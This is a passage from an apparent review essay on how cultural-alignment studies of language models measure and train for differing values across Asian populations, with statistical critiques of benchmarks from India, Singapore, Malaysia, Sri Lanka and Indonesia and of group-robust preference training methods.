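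People within a region often disagreed too. Across all regions and questions, 47 percent of the groups of five failed to reach a consensus. When two regions both had an answer, they agreed between 60 and 68 percent of the time, depending on the pair. A single "Indian" answer will therefore often suit two regions, but much less often all five regions.

The researchers then asked eight models 1,630 questions that named a region, such as what people in South India usually give new parents. Another model graded the replies. Depending on the model, 13.4 to 20.9 percent of replies were fully correct and 11 to 18 percent were wrong. The rest were partly correct, usually because they added material beyond the expected answer. Of 100 partly correct replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 had this fault alone. When asked which colours people in West India avoid, for instance, models gave the expected answer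 (black, on auspicious holidays) but added material about mourning and particular weekdays. Some of these additions may be real customs that the five participants didn't mention.

The ranking of the models depends on whether one counts fully correct replies or wrong ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL had the most fully correct replies, at 20.9 percent, but also the most wrong ones, at 17.8 percent. Claude had the fewest wrong replies, at 10.6 percent.

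To find out which region the models treat as the default, the researchers used 79 multiple-choice questions that named no region and offered different regions' answers as options. A model with no preference would choose each region's answer about 20 percent of the time. The models chose the Centre's answer 25 to 29 percent of the time and the North's 22 to 26 percent, but the West's only 13 to 18 percent. Madhusudan and colleagues attribute this pattern to the large amount of Hindi text online and to the influence of Bollywood, but they did not test either explanation. The Bollywood explanation fits poorly with the West's low share, because Bollywood's studios are in Mumbai, which is in the West.

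It is also unclear whether 20 percent is the right target, because the regions have different populations and a model meant to give the answer most Indians would give should favour the larger ones. When a question named its region, the models did about equally well on all five, so their preference for the North and Centre is not evidence of greater knowledge of those regions. Similarly, their preference for Japanese examples did not mean that their knowledge of Japan was best.

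### Subgroups in Singapore

Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, used a much larger sample, the 2,012 Singaporeans in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey. They grouped respondents by sex, age, ethnicity and religion, singly and in pairs, which gave groups such as Malay women or Buddhists aged 45 to 54. For each of the 98 groups with at least 30 respondents, they found the most common answer to each of 214 questions.

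They measured how much a set of groups disagreed on a question as

D = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m) / log₂ min(S, C),

where p(m) is the share of groups whose most common answer is m, S is the number of groups and C is the number of options. The score is 0 if every group has the same most common answer and 1 if the groups' answers are spread as evenly as possible. It averaged 0.32 for questions about religious values and 0.08 for those about trust and membership of organisations. On 49 questions, all the groups had the same most common answer.

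The characteristics that mattered varied by question. When asked about a war involving Singapore, women aged 35 and over most often said they were very worried, while men of every age most often said they were not much worried. Age mattered more when people rated, from 1 to 10, how essential taxing the rich to help the poor is to democracy. People aged 25 to 34 most often chose 5, and those aged 65 and over most often chose 10.

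The score can exaggerate small differences, because two groups with nearly identical answer distributions may still have different most common answers. When Tan and colleagues compared the full distributions, religion remained the most divisive topic, but the order of the other topics was almost unrelated to the first ranking.

The researchers then told models to answer as a typical Singaporean from a given group. For 48 of the groups, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the group's most common answer 57.4 percent of the time, while seven smaller open models averaged 45.0 percent. After the researchers fine-tuned these seven on the answers of the other 50 groups, their average rose to 62.4 percent. The gains ranged from 3 points for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 36 for Sailor2, a model built for Southeast Asia.

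This is weaker evidence than Tan and colleagues suggest that models can work out the values of groups they have not seen. Buddhists aged 45 to 54 were a new combination, but the training data had included Buddhists and people aged 45 to 54 separately. The respondents and the 214 questions were also the same. A model could improve a good deal by learning the most common answer among all Singaporeans and repeating it for every group. The main results do not include a comparison with this strategy, so it is hard to tell how much the models learned about the groups.

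The gains also carried over poorly to conversation. Another model judged whether the fine-tuned models' written replies or GPT-4.1's better matched the group's values. The fine-tuned models' win rate was only about 2 percentage points higher than before training. Training also had an unwelcome effect on Llama 3.2 3B, which had refused for all 98 groups to rate how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, but afterward gave a rating every time.

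Tan and colleagues report that fine-tuning narrowed the differences between groups in accuracy but widened the differences in how far wrong the answers were. Both conclusions depend on how one measures a gap. The table shows the averages of the seven open models for the 13 groups defined by age and ethnicity, before and after training:

| Measure | Worst group | Best group | Gap | Gap as a share of the larger figure |
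|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 38.1 → 55.2 | 48.9 → 67.7 | 10.8 → 12.5 | 22% → 18% |
| Average error (0 is best) | 0.313 → 0.215 | 0.232 → 0.145 | 0.081 → 0.070 | 26% → 33% |

The researchers used the last column. Simple subtraction gives the opposite of what they report, with the accuracy gap widening and the error gap narrowing. But on either measure, Malays aged 55 to 64 did worst after training, and their accuracy rose the least of the 13 groups. Across all ages, accuracy rose from 41 to 61 percent for Malays and from 44 to 67 percent for Chinese Singaporeans.

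### Several acceptable answers in Malaysia

Both INDICA and the Singapore study give each group one approved answer per question. *Hidden Consensus* considers questions with several good answers, and its opening example is the year of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. A person from Kuala Lumpur might reasonably say 1957 and a person from Sabah 1963. If a developer keeps only the more popular answer, the model will learn to give only that date.

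The paper turns this into a formal argument. Let A(x, y) be the share of raters who accept reply y to prompt x, and let V(x) be the set of replies that are valid from some legitimate cultural, historical or regional point of view. A rule that keeps one winner selects

y* = arg max A(x, y),

the reply with the highest acceptance. If V(x) contains more than one reply, y* must leave out at least one of them. This is true almost by definition. The more useful point is that a low acceptance rate does not tell a developer whether a reply is bad or is valid from a point of view that few of the raters share.

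The argument has limits. An ordinary reward model scores every reply instead of keeping only the winner, and a single reply about independence can give both dates. The problem is harder to avoid with advice, where a reply may have to recommend one course of action. The proof also assumes that somebody has already decided which points of view are legitimate.

In the experiment, 20 Malaysians judged whether each of three replies to a prompt was acceptable. They could accept any number of the replies, including none. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. On 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two replies were each acceptable to at least two of the three raters.

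*Hidden Consensus* presents this as a sign that cultural viewpoints coexist and suggests that the true figure is probably higher. But the raters accepted 65 percent of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, each reply would have had a 72 percent chance of winning a majority, and about 80 percent of prompts would have had at least two replies that did. The result shows that keeping only the winning reply discards others that people find acceptable, but it is not evidence that culture explains why they accept them.

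The study's design could not have linked the judgments to ethnicity. The researchers randomly assigned three raters to each prompt, so all three people judging a question about Sabah might have come from Peninsular Malaysia. Of the 20 participants, nine were Chinese, five were Malay, two were Indian and four were from indigenous groups.

A poll cited in the paper is better evidence of division within Malaysia. In 2024, the Merdeka Center, a Malaysian polling organisation, asked young people about the privileges of the Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49 percent wanted to keep the privileges and 48 percent preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. But 73 percent of Malay respondents wanted to keep them, while 65 percent of respondents in East Malaysia (Sabah and Sarawak) preferred equal treatment. A model that matched the national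 split would not represent either group well.

### Who decides what a country values

*LKValues* (Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues, 2026) used a survey to identify Sri Lankan values that a language model could be made to follow. The researchers drew up 51 candidate values, most from international questionnaires and 15 from chatbots asked about Sri Lankan society. They then surveyed 205 volunteers about these values online, in Sinhala, Tamil and English, and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed.

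The eleven rejected values include peace (32 percent), democracy (11 percent) and anti-corruption (8 percent). The wording of the questions is a more likely cause of these low figures than indifference, since Sri Lanka's civil war ended only in 2009 and 92 percent of the volunteers endorsed accountability. The researchers noticed that many people rated "political freedom" as unimportant when asked about it by name but were more favourable when a question described a situation involving it.

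The cut-off also separates values with similar support. Equality stayed on the list with 52 percent and community fell off with 47 percent, although each figure has a margin of error of about five points. Even that margin assumes a random sample, but the respondents were online volunteers.

A majority vote favours the largest group. Of the 205 volunteers, 162 were Sinhalese, so a value endorsed by 64 percent of them would have passed without anyone else's support. Tamil speakers could answer the survey in their own language, but the resulting training data and test are only in Sinhala and English.

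The test asks models to judge which statements about a situation are justifiable. Google's Gemma 4 31B got 95 percent right without any training on Sri Lankan values, and it made little difference whether the prompt mentioned Sri Lankan or universal values. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that values such as respect and responsibility are not unique to Sri Lanka. The test probably measures widely shared morality and competence in Sinhala more than anything particular to the country. The team's fine-tuning raised the Sinhala score of one small Qwen model from 49 to 80 percent but lowered the score of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, from 66 to 41 percent.

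Indonesia's official state ideology, Pancasila, consists of belief in one God, humanity, national unity, democracy and social justice. For *Pancasila-Dilemmas*, Supryadi, Irfan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to turn articles from the news site Kompas into dilemmas, each with four possible actions and no correct answer. Two Indonesian doctoral students checked the dilemmas, and 1,834 remained. The researchers then recruited 185 Indonesians from 17 ethnic groups, and five of them answered each question.

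Official values did not lead people to the same decisions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was between 0.17 and 0.19 for every principle and lowest for national unity. On average, 61.6 percent of respondents chose a question's most popular action, which is the most that a model giving one answer per question could match. The best models matched about 51 percent.

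Supryadi and colleagues call this a substantial misalignment with Indonesian preferences. But if the four options were about equally popular overall, the agreement scores imply that two Indonesians chose the same action only about 40 percent of the time. In that case, the best models predicted an Indonesian's choice more accurately than another Indonesian's choice would have.

Telling models to answer as a citizen guided by Pancasila slightly lowered most models' scores. The researchers suspect that models understand the ideology poorly. It is also possible that Indonesians don't consult it when they face a dilemma.

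The study also includes four Southeast Asian models, three of them versions of SEA-LION, and the models they were built from. The regional models matched the Indonesians' choices at most 1.3 percentage points more often than the models they were built from, and the gain was below one point in most comparisons.

The researchers recorded each participant's religion and ethnicity but did not report results by group, and five people per question would hardly have been enough to do so. The scores therefore measure fit with Indonesians as a whole. A model could match Javanese Muslims well and Papuan Christians badly, and the scores would not show the difference.

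### How finely to divide

Dividing populations further is the obvious remedy, but no level of division is clearly the last. INDICA's South region combines speakers of Tamil, Malayalam, Kannada and Telugu, and INDICA does not separate castes or religions within any region. Madhusudan and colleagues say they could not recruit enough people for a finer division within their budget.

Groups shrink quickly when researchers combine characteristics. The Singapore study used two sexes, six age groups, three ethnic groups and seven religious categories. Combining all four would create 252 groups, with an average of eight respondents each. Tan and colleagues combined only two at a time and still had to leave out the 15 Indian Protestants, 14 Indian Catholics and 10 Eurasians in the survey. Finer analyses lose small minorities first, although national averages often describe these people worst.

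Groups that pass the threshold can still be too small. With 30 respondents, chance can shift a percentage by 18 points in either direction. Tan and colleagues defend their smaller groups by showing that the most common answer led the second most common by about as much as in larger groups. But a ten-point lead is 150 people in a group of 1,500 and only three in a group of 30, where a few different respondents could reverse it.

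The earlier rule for when pooling gives better estimates applies here too. If opinion on a yes-or-no question is fairly evenly split, a group of 30 in the Singapore sample must differ from the national average by more than 9 points for its own average to be the better estimate of its views. For one of INDICA's regions, which had five of the 25 participants, the difference must be more than 20 points.

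Better data would not remove the risk of stereotyping. On a ten-point scale, only a fifth of a group's members may have chosen its most common answer. A model that gives this answer for every Malay man of 60 replaces a stereotype of Singaporeans with a narrower one based on ethnicity, age and sex. Tan and colleagues warn against assuming that a person's group determines what they think.

The right level of grouping also depends on the question. In INDICA, all five regions gave the same answer to 23 percent of the questions about traffic and transport but to only 2 percent of those about festivals and rituals. These figures are lower than the overall 39.4 percent because they include questions on which some regions had no consensus. In Singapore, worry about war differs by sex, and views on taxing the rich differ by age, so dividing everyone by ethnicity would miss both differences.

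It seems more sensible to start from the national figures and divide them by group only where there is enough data to show a difference on the topic. Where there isn't, the user can often supply details that a model could only guess from a group label. For example, someone looking for a gift for new parents in Chennai can mention that the family already has plenty of bangles.

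## What evaluations should measure and report

Dividing a population more finely helps only if the resulting scores are reliable. A cultural score depends on the model, the people whose answers serve as the comparison, and how the questions are asked.

### How much scores depend on the test

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They changed only the format, reversing the order of the answers in one comparison and asking for an answer's number instead of its text in another. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation (typical distance from the average) among the publics of 15 countries.

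Whether an evaluation offers a neutral option can change its result. Other researchers had concluded that GPT-4o values lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o no neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. When they added one, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. The model may still be biased, since a neutral answer is also an easy way to avoid a question. But a ranking that disappears when the model can decline to give one is weak evidence of its values.

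Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured several sources of noise separately. They asked 12 models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, using 30 versions of the system prompt. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the person the model should answer as, such as a typical individual or a world citizen. They also repeated one version with ten random seeds, which are numbers that determine a model's random choices. For each model and question, they calculated

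noise-to-signal ratio = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) / σ(models),

where each σ is a standard deviation and the last one is the spread between the models' average answers.

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs (42 percent). Changing only the tone moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.1. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its first answer in 25 of 29 rewordings, though often by only a point or two on a ten-point scale.

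This ratio cannot show whether noise exceeds the differences between countries, because the denominator is the spread between models. If all the models gave nearly the same answer, the ratio could be high even for a model whose answers hardly varied. Adding the two kinds of noise also overstates their total if they are independent. If each is 0.6 times the spread between models, the sum gives a ratio of 1.2, but the usual formula for independent errors gives √(0.6² + 0.6²), or 0.85. Nine of the 12 models are small (at most eight billion parameters), and their median ratio was 1.05, compared with 0.46 for the three commercial models.

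Neither study tested Asian countries separately, but the survey figures given earlier allow a rough comparison. Across the twelve places with figures for both questions, the standard deviation is 0.34 for the share of people who call religion very important and 0.19 for the share who favour same-sex marriage. Asian publics therefore differ on these questions by more than a format effect of 0.114, although neighbours such as Thailand and Cambodia can be much closer to each other.

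The gaps between a model's scores for these publics are much smaller. GPT-5's representativeness score was six points higher for Japan than for Vietnam. If a new format moves a model's answers by 5 percent of the length of the scale, each country's score can change by up to five points, and the gap between two countries by up to ten. The gap changes most when the model's answers lie between those of the two publics, because moving closer to one means moving away from the other. If both publics' answers are on the same side of the model's, their scores rise or fall together. So a six-point gap could be real or a product of the format, and researchers can find out only by repeating the test in several formats.

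### Whether matching a survey measures culture

Even a stable score could measure the wrong thing. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, argue that comparing models with survey statistics "goes astray" because what a group regards as its own culture often has little to do with the social divisions that surveys record. For example, people in Portugal love fado music whatever their level of education. The researchers also object that survey matching implies a model can handle only one culture.

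Their alternative is a test of shared knowledge, with 327 questions that anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer. The questions are in European Portuguese but do not name the country. If the question is who the first king was, for example, the model has to assume that the user means Portugal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without an instruction to assume a Portuguese context. Gervásio is a version of Llama fine-tuned for Portuguese.

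| Model | Question only (%) | Told to assume Portugal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36 | 78 |
| Gervásio 70B | 40 | 61 |
| Llama 70B | 26 | 63 |

Gervásio beats Llama by 14 points without the instruction but does slightly worse than Llama with it. Fine-tuning seems to have taught Gervásio to assume Portugal by default rather than to know more about the country. A similar test in Asia could ask questions in Malay without naming a country, to show whether a model gives Malaysian or Singaporean answers.

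The best reply to the objection is that disagreement is part of a culture. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, point out that some Danes oppose abortion, but the subject is much less contentious in Denmark than in the United States. People disagree in both countries, but the distributions of their answers differ. Branco and colleagues cannot measure this, because their rules require every question to have one factual answer that everyone in the country knows. Under those rules, a Malaysian team would have to omit the year of independence or accept only one of two defensible answers. Survey matching also doesn't restrict a model to one culture, since researchers can name each country in turn and compare the model's answers with those of that country's public.

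The objection is more convincing as a complaint about the name "cultural alignment", since survey scores cover only stated opinions. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (2025), which analyses 20 culture benchmarks, criticises the premise that surveys can capture a culture. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) cites evidence that irrelevant changes in a prompt's style can alter a model's opinions as much as cultural instructions do. It also warns that questionnaires can miss a cultural perspective that appears in a model's writing. Reporting opinions, knowledge and advice as separate scores would be clearer.

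### Choosing whose answers to compare

Rystrøm and colleagues show how much the choice of reference population can matter. They asked six models from OpenAI and Google to imagine surveying random people on a range of topics, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. For each topic, they compared the share of imagined replies in favour with the share of real people in favour, scoring the same replies against several populations.

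In English, all six models were closer to Americans than to people in English-speaking countries as a whole, so a developer could report a better English score by comparing its model only with Americans. In Dutch, five of the six were closer to Americans than to the Dutch, while in Portuguese none was closer to Americans than to the Portuguese and Brazilians. Developers testing in Chinese face the same choice, since they could compare a model with people in mainland China, Taiwan, Singapore or all three together.

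Their score is a rank correlation, which measures how closely the model's ranking of topics by support matches the public's. A model that overstated support for every topic by 20 points could still get a perfect score.

Random variation lowers a correlation too. Resampling the human respondents produced two sets of results that correlated at between 0.66 and 0.84, depending on the country. Models were less consistent, and a model's consistency predicted its fit with the survey better than its language skills did. A standard formula puts the highest correlation one can expect at roughly the square root of the product of the two consistencies. If a model's repeated answers correlate at 0.36 and the survey's at 0.81, a model with exactly the right underlying opinions would still score only about 0.54.

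Researchers mostly define the reference population by place or language. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, reviewed 105 benchmarks and found that 37.9 percent of the cultural groups covered were defined by region and 28.9 percent by language. They classed 97.1 percent of the datasets as focused on the majority, which leaves about three that assess variety within a group. In a case study of nine Asian countries, they also found important gaps between what the benchmarks cover and the cultural biases seen in practice.

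### Testing country against other characteristics

Whether country is the right division is a question that researchers can test. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, by a team at Ghent University, does so with the answers of 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all European. For each of the ten models, a person's score on one question is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options,

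and the researchers average this over all the questions. Because every score belongs to an individual, they can compare the effect of country with that of 15 other characteristics, including religion, education and income.

Country alone explained between 7.3 percent (Mistral Large) and 27.8 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in people's scores. For the other eight models, it explained 15 to 22 percent. The 15 personal characteristics together explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and the personal characteristics combined explained 28 to 43 percent, so most of the variation remained unexplained.

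Differences in population makeup, such as the share of graduates or religious people, explained little of the variation between countries. When the team reweighted each national sample to resemble the whole survey population, the differences between countries hardly shrank. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.025 to 0.024. The best- and worst-matched countries, Sweden and Bulgaria, were nine points apart. The widest gap within any personal characteristic was five points, between Protestants and Muslims.

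The choice of questions also affected the result. For most models, country explained much less of the variation on 21 questions about general personal values than on the full set, which included opinions on matters such as same-sex couples and the European Union. A test of abstract values could therefore make countries look more alike than a test of practical disputes.

The researchers also calculated how a model would score if it always chose the middle of the scale. This check is useful because the two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tended to give answers near the middle. Hedging may have raised their scores, as it helped models match Mongolia in an earlier comparison. The main scores leave out eight questions, mostly about controversial topics or particular institutions, that at least one model never answered.

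World Values Survey data would allow a similar study of Asia. Researchers could first test how well a broad label such as "East Asian" or "South Asian" predicts people's answers, then add country, and then religion, age and education. Pooling countries would be reasonable for questions where adding country improved the predictions only slightly.

### A pan-Asian category and its subgroups

Education researchers have tested a "pan-Asian" category in this way. *Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (Le, Angell and colleagues, 2025) used physics test results from 16,810 students at 64 American institutions. Until spring 2022, the data had a single category for Asian students. After that, students could choose more specific identities, such as Chinese, Filipino or both White and Korean, which produced 19 Asian subgroups with at least ten students each.

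The researchers used a multilevel model, which estimates all the groups together and pulls small groups' averages towards what the rest of the data predicts. In the simplest version, the weight on a group's own average is

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true group averages around their predicted values, σ is the standard deviation of students within a group, and n is the number of students. If τ is 5 points and σ is 20, a group of 20 students gets a weight of 0.56 on its own average, and a group of 250 gets 0.94. This is a compromise between ignoring small groups and trusting a handful of results.

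Asian students, grouped as a single category, averaged 43.2 percent before the course and 57.6 percent after it, a gain of 14.4 points. After the course, subgroup averages ranged from 49.5 to 64.9 percent, a gap of 15.4 points, which is larger than the average gain over the course.

Subgroups were on average 4.0 points from the pan-Asian figure. Part of this distance comes from uncertainty in the estimates, because with intervals as wide as the study's, the average distance would be about 2 points even if every subgroup's true average equalled the pan-Asian one. Le and colleagues write that 15 of the 19 subgroups clearly differed from the pan-Asian average after the course, but only six of their printed intervals exclude it.

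The pan-Asian and subgroup figures also come from different years. This probably matters little for the overall level, because the simple average of the 19 subgroups, 57.4 percent, is almost the same as the earlier pan-Asian figure. Some of the differences between subgroups may reflect the type of university students attended, since the share at the most research-intensive universities ranged from 18 to 64 percent by subgroup. Race and ethnicity, including non-Asian groups, accounted for only 4.2 percent of the variation in scores before any adjustment, so a student's group is a poor predictor of how well that student knows physics.

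The same method would work for language models, with people's alignment scores in place of their physics results. It would give an estimate for a small group such as Eurasians in Singapore, with an interval wide enough to reflect how little data there is.

### Zero scores in tiny groups

*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what can go wrong without such a method. Its 23,763 questions are based on the preferences of 1,396 people from 74 countries and regions for qualities such as creativity, factual accuracy and safety. Three language models judge whether a reply follows those preferences.

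Overall, the five models that Liang and colleagues tested satisfied people's preferences on 63 to 79 percent of the questions. But all five scored 0 percent for East Asians who were aged 65 or over, widowed, divorced or separated, or who did not state their gender. They warn that these groups are too small to show that the models fail older East Asians completely, but they do not report how many people were in each group.

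The other figures suggest that some groups contain only one person. The benchmark averages 17 questions per person, and the printed scores for non-binary East Asians, 11.1, 38.9 and 66.7 percent, match 2, 7 and 12 successes out of 18. If a score of zero comes from one person, an error in that person's profile or preferences could have caused it for all five models.

Treating 18 questions about one person as 18 independent observations makes a result look far more certain than it is. If a model has no successes in 18 independent trials, its true success rate is probably below 15 percent (a 95 percent upper limit). If it never satisfies the one person tested, the same calculation shows only that it would probably satisfy less than 95 percent of similar people. Evaluators should report the number of people in each group and base the interval on that number, not on the number of replies.

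### A reporting protocol

The following table gives invented results for one model. The score is representativeness multiplied by 100. The last column shows the score of a model that spreads its answers evenly over the options for every question.

| Group | People surveyed | Share of population (%) | Score | 95% interval | Evenly spread answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,500 | 70 | 88 | 87–89 | 84 |
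| Country B | 1,200 | 20 | 84 | 83–85 | 80 |
| Country C, majority religion | 1,000 | 8 | 80 | 79–81 | 81 |
| Country C, minority religion | 60 | 2 | 71 | 66–76 | 70 |

A second table summarises the groups:

| Summary | Points |
|---|---|
| Average weighted by population | 86 |
| Average with groups weighted equally | 81 |
| Worst group | 71 |
| Spread between best and worst groups | 17 |
| Noise floor for gaps between groups | 5 |

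The noise floor is the largest change in the gap between any two groups when the evaluator altered only the wording, option order, tone or random seed. Countries A and B are four points apart, which is below the noise floor, so the evaluator should not rank them. Their intervals do not overlap, but those intervals cover only sampling error in the survey. The minority in Country C is 17 points behind Country A, which is more than either kind of error can explain. The model scores 80 for the majority in Country C, but spreading answers evenly across the options would score at least as high, so the 80 is not evidence that the model has any information about that group's opinions.

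The population-weighted average of 86 mostly reflects Country A. Reporting both averages shows how much the weights matter, and readers who prefer other weights can calculate a new average from the first table.

The worst group's score is usually too low because it is the lowest of many uncertain scores. If ten groups all had a true score of 80, and each measured score had a standard error of 3 points, the lowest would be about 75 on average. Small samples also lower a group's score. Suppose exactly half of a group would say yes to a question and the model's answer is also 50 percent. In a random sample of 30 people, the share who say yes will typically miss 50 percent by about 7 points, which reduces a perfect score of 100 to about 93. With 1,000 people, the score would be about 99. Evaluators can estimate this effect by scoring random samples of the same size against the rest of the group.

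When a model simulates individual people, the report should also include dispersion retention for each group.

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their methods before running a test, as many social scientists do. For a study of Asian publics, the plan should specify the groups, reference populations, weights, prompts and main measure. Choosing the measure in advance matters because two measures can give very different impressions of the same model, as *Mind the Gap* found for Taiwan.

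Nguyen and Ahmad suggest dropping any question on which a model's noise-to-signal ratio exceeds 1. In their data, this would remove more than half of the questions for three of the 12 models, so models would be tested on different sets of questions. It would also remove the question on abortion, one of the issues that separate countries on the map, for over half of the models that answered it. Keeping such questions and reporting the noise beside each result would preserve the comparison.

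Evaluators should also report refusals in a separate column. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions of the prompt. If an evaluator leaves those questions out without reporting it, the model's score will cover only the less contentious subjects.

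## How training can preserve differences between groups

If an evaluation shows that a model serves a group badly, the developer can change the feedback, the training goal, the model's design or the prompt. Feedback comes first, because no later step can separate people's preferences if nobody recorded who chose what.

### Collecting feedback from each group

The simplest change is to recruit raters from each group separately and to store the rater's group and an anonymous identifier with every judgement. Recruiting should include extra members of small minorities, as Pew's interviews in India did, because a minority of 2 percent would supply only 20 people in a proportional sample of 1,000.

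Covering each group well takes many raters. Estimating a group's split on a yes-or-no question to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 people, so ten countries with three groups each would need roughly 2,900. OpenAI hired 40 for InstructGPT. The raters' records would also contain sensitive facts such as religion or caste.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (AAAI 2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how such choices affect a trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters of the same reply disagreed about 85 percent of the time. The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the ratings and used GPT-4o-mini to score the results.

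Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', or White raters' instead of Black raters', raised emotional awareness by nearly 5 points. These differences do not show that each model suited the group whose ratings it was trained on. Black raters had found the original replies more emotionally aware than White raters did, so training on their ratings probably changed the models less, and no Black raters judged the resulting models.

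The treatment of disagreement made a larger difference:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average for each reply | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| First rater only | 14.6 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 3.9 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve disagreement. Part of the advantage of doing so may come from having more data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different replies, and raters agreed on about 260 of those. Comparing averaging with majority voting is fairer, because each gives at most one rating per reply, and averaging still did much better. But averaging also pools the raters. It keeps some information about how strongly people felt but discards who felt it, so the experiment is better evidence for using detailed ratings than for keeping groups separate.

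A five-point scale reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 for a two-point scale, although the two-point version also left out neutral ratings. When models were trained for both qualities at once, DPO cut toxicity by 15.9 points, and group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method, cut it by 2.0. The "group" in that name means a set of replies to one prompt, not a group of people.

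The experiment included no Asian country, and its political and racial categories are of little use for understanding divisions by caste in India or by region in Indonesia. The results about scales and voting depend less on who the raters are, so they seem more likely to apply in Asia. They still need testing there, because people in different countries may use the ends of a scale differently.

### Training for the worst-off group

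With group records in hand, a developer can replace the single pooled reward, which cannot equal every group's own reward. The max-min objective of Chakraborty and colleagues is

π* = arg max over π of { min over u of E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π₀) },

where π is the model being trained, rᵤ is group u's reward for reply y to prompt x, E is the average over prompts and replies, and π₀ is the starting model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model to raise it.

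Suppose one group makes up 80 percent of users. Model A gives this group a reward of 0.9 and everyone else 0.2, while Model B gives them 0.7 and 0.6. Model A has the higher average reward, 0.76 against 0.68, but max-min training favors Model B because its lowest group reward is higher, 0.6 against 0.2.

The method can work without demographic labels. Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models, assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices, retrain each model on its raters' choices, and repeat. With two groups of users simulated by GPT-4, this sorted every user correctly after four rounds. Real nationalities and religions overlap much more than these simulated groups, and the developer has to choose the number of groups in advance.

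In one test, GPT-4 used each group's standards to compare the trained models' replies with the original model's. The model trained in the ordinary way, on equal amounts of data from both groups, won 56 percent of comparisons for one group and 52 percent for the other. The model given max-min training won 57.5 and 60 percent. The test used only 50 prompts, so the second group's gain of 8 percentage points amounts to about four prompts.

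It is also hard to decide which group is worst off. People's choices between answers show only how the answers differ in reward. Adding five to every score in one group's reward model would leave its predicted choices unchanged, but could stop that group from counting as the worst off. Developers therefore need a common reference point, such as the starting model, from which to measure each group's improvement.

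Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid separate reward models by working with the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices:

min over π of max over g of L_g(π).

The algorithm gives each group a weight and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the group's loss. If two equally weighted groups have losses of 0.9 and 0.5, one update with a step size of 1 changes their weights to about 60 and 40 percent. *MPO* (2025) similarly describes max-min training as equivalent to training on a weighted average of rewards under the least favourable weights.

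Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of this on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Google's small Gemma 2B and naming the group in each prompt. The method improved the worst group's results and narrowed the gaps between countries. The algorithm gave more weight to the second and fifth groups, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the paper's list, than to the other three. Japan had the most data of the five, so a shortage of examples cannot have been its problem. If India, China and Japan had been combined into a single "Asian" group, the algorithm could not have given Japan a different weight from the other two.

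The training pairs set each country's most common answer against another option, which removed disagreement within countries. If that disagreement were included, the algorithm could keep adding weight to a divided group without helping it, because the group's loss would stay high. A group that splits evenly on every pair has a DPO loss of at least 0.69, however good the model is, while a group that splits 90 to 10 can reach 0.33. Ramesh and colleagues also warn that protecting the worst-performing group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting to balance the two. *TPO* (2026) extends group-robust training to changes within a group, both in the prompts people send and in the answers they prefer.

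### Partial pooling

A small group's data may be too noisy to use alone. Partial pooling, the method behind the subgroup estimates in the physics study, combines each group's own result with a shared average:

w × (group's own result) + (1 − w) × (shared average),

where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²/n) and n is now the number of raters.

Suppose that 50 percent of people in the average country prefer a tactful reply to a blunt one, and that countries typically differ from this average by 10 points (τ). For a fairly even choice between two options, the standard deviation of individual answers (σ) is about 50 points.

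| Country | Raters | Own result (%) | Weight on own result | Estimate (%) | Typical error: own result, shared average, partial pooling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 62 | 0.94 | 61 | 2.5, 10, 2.4 |
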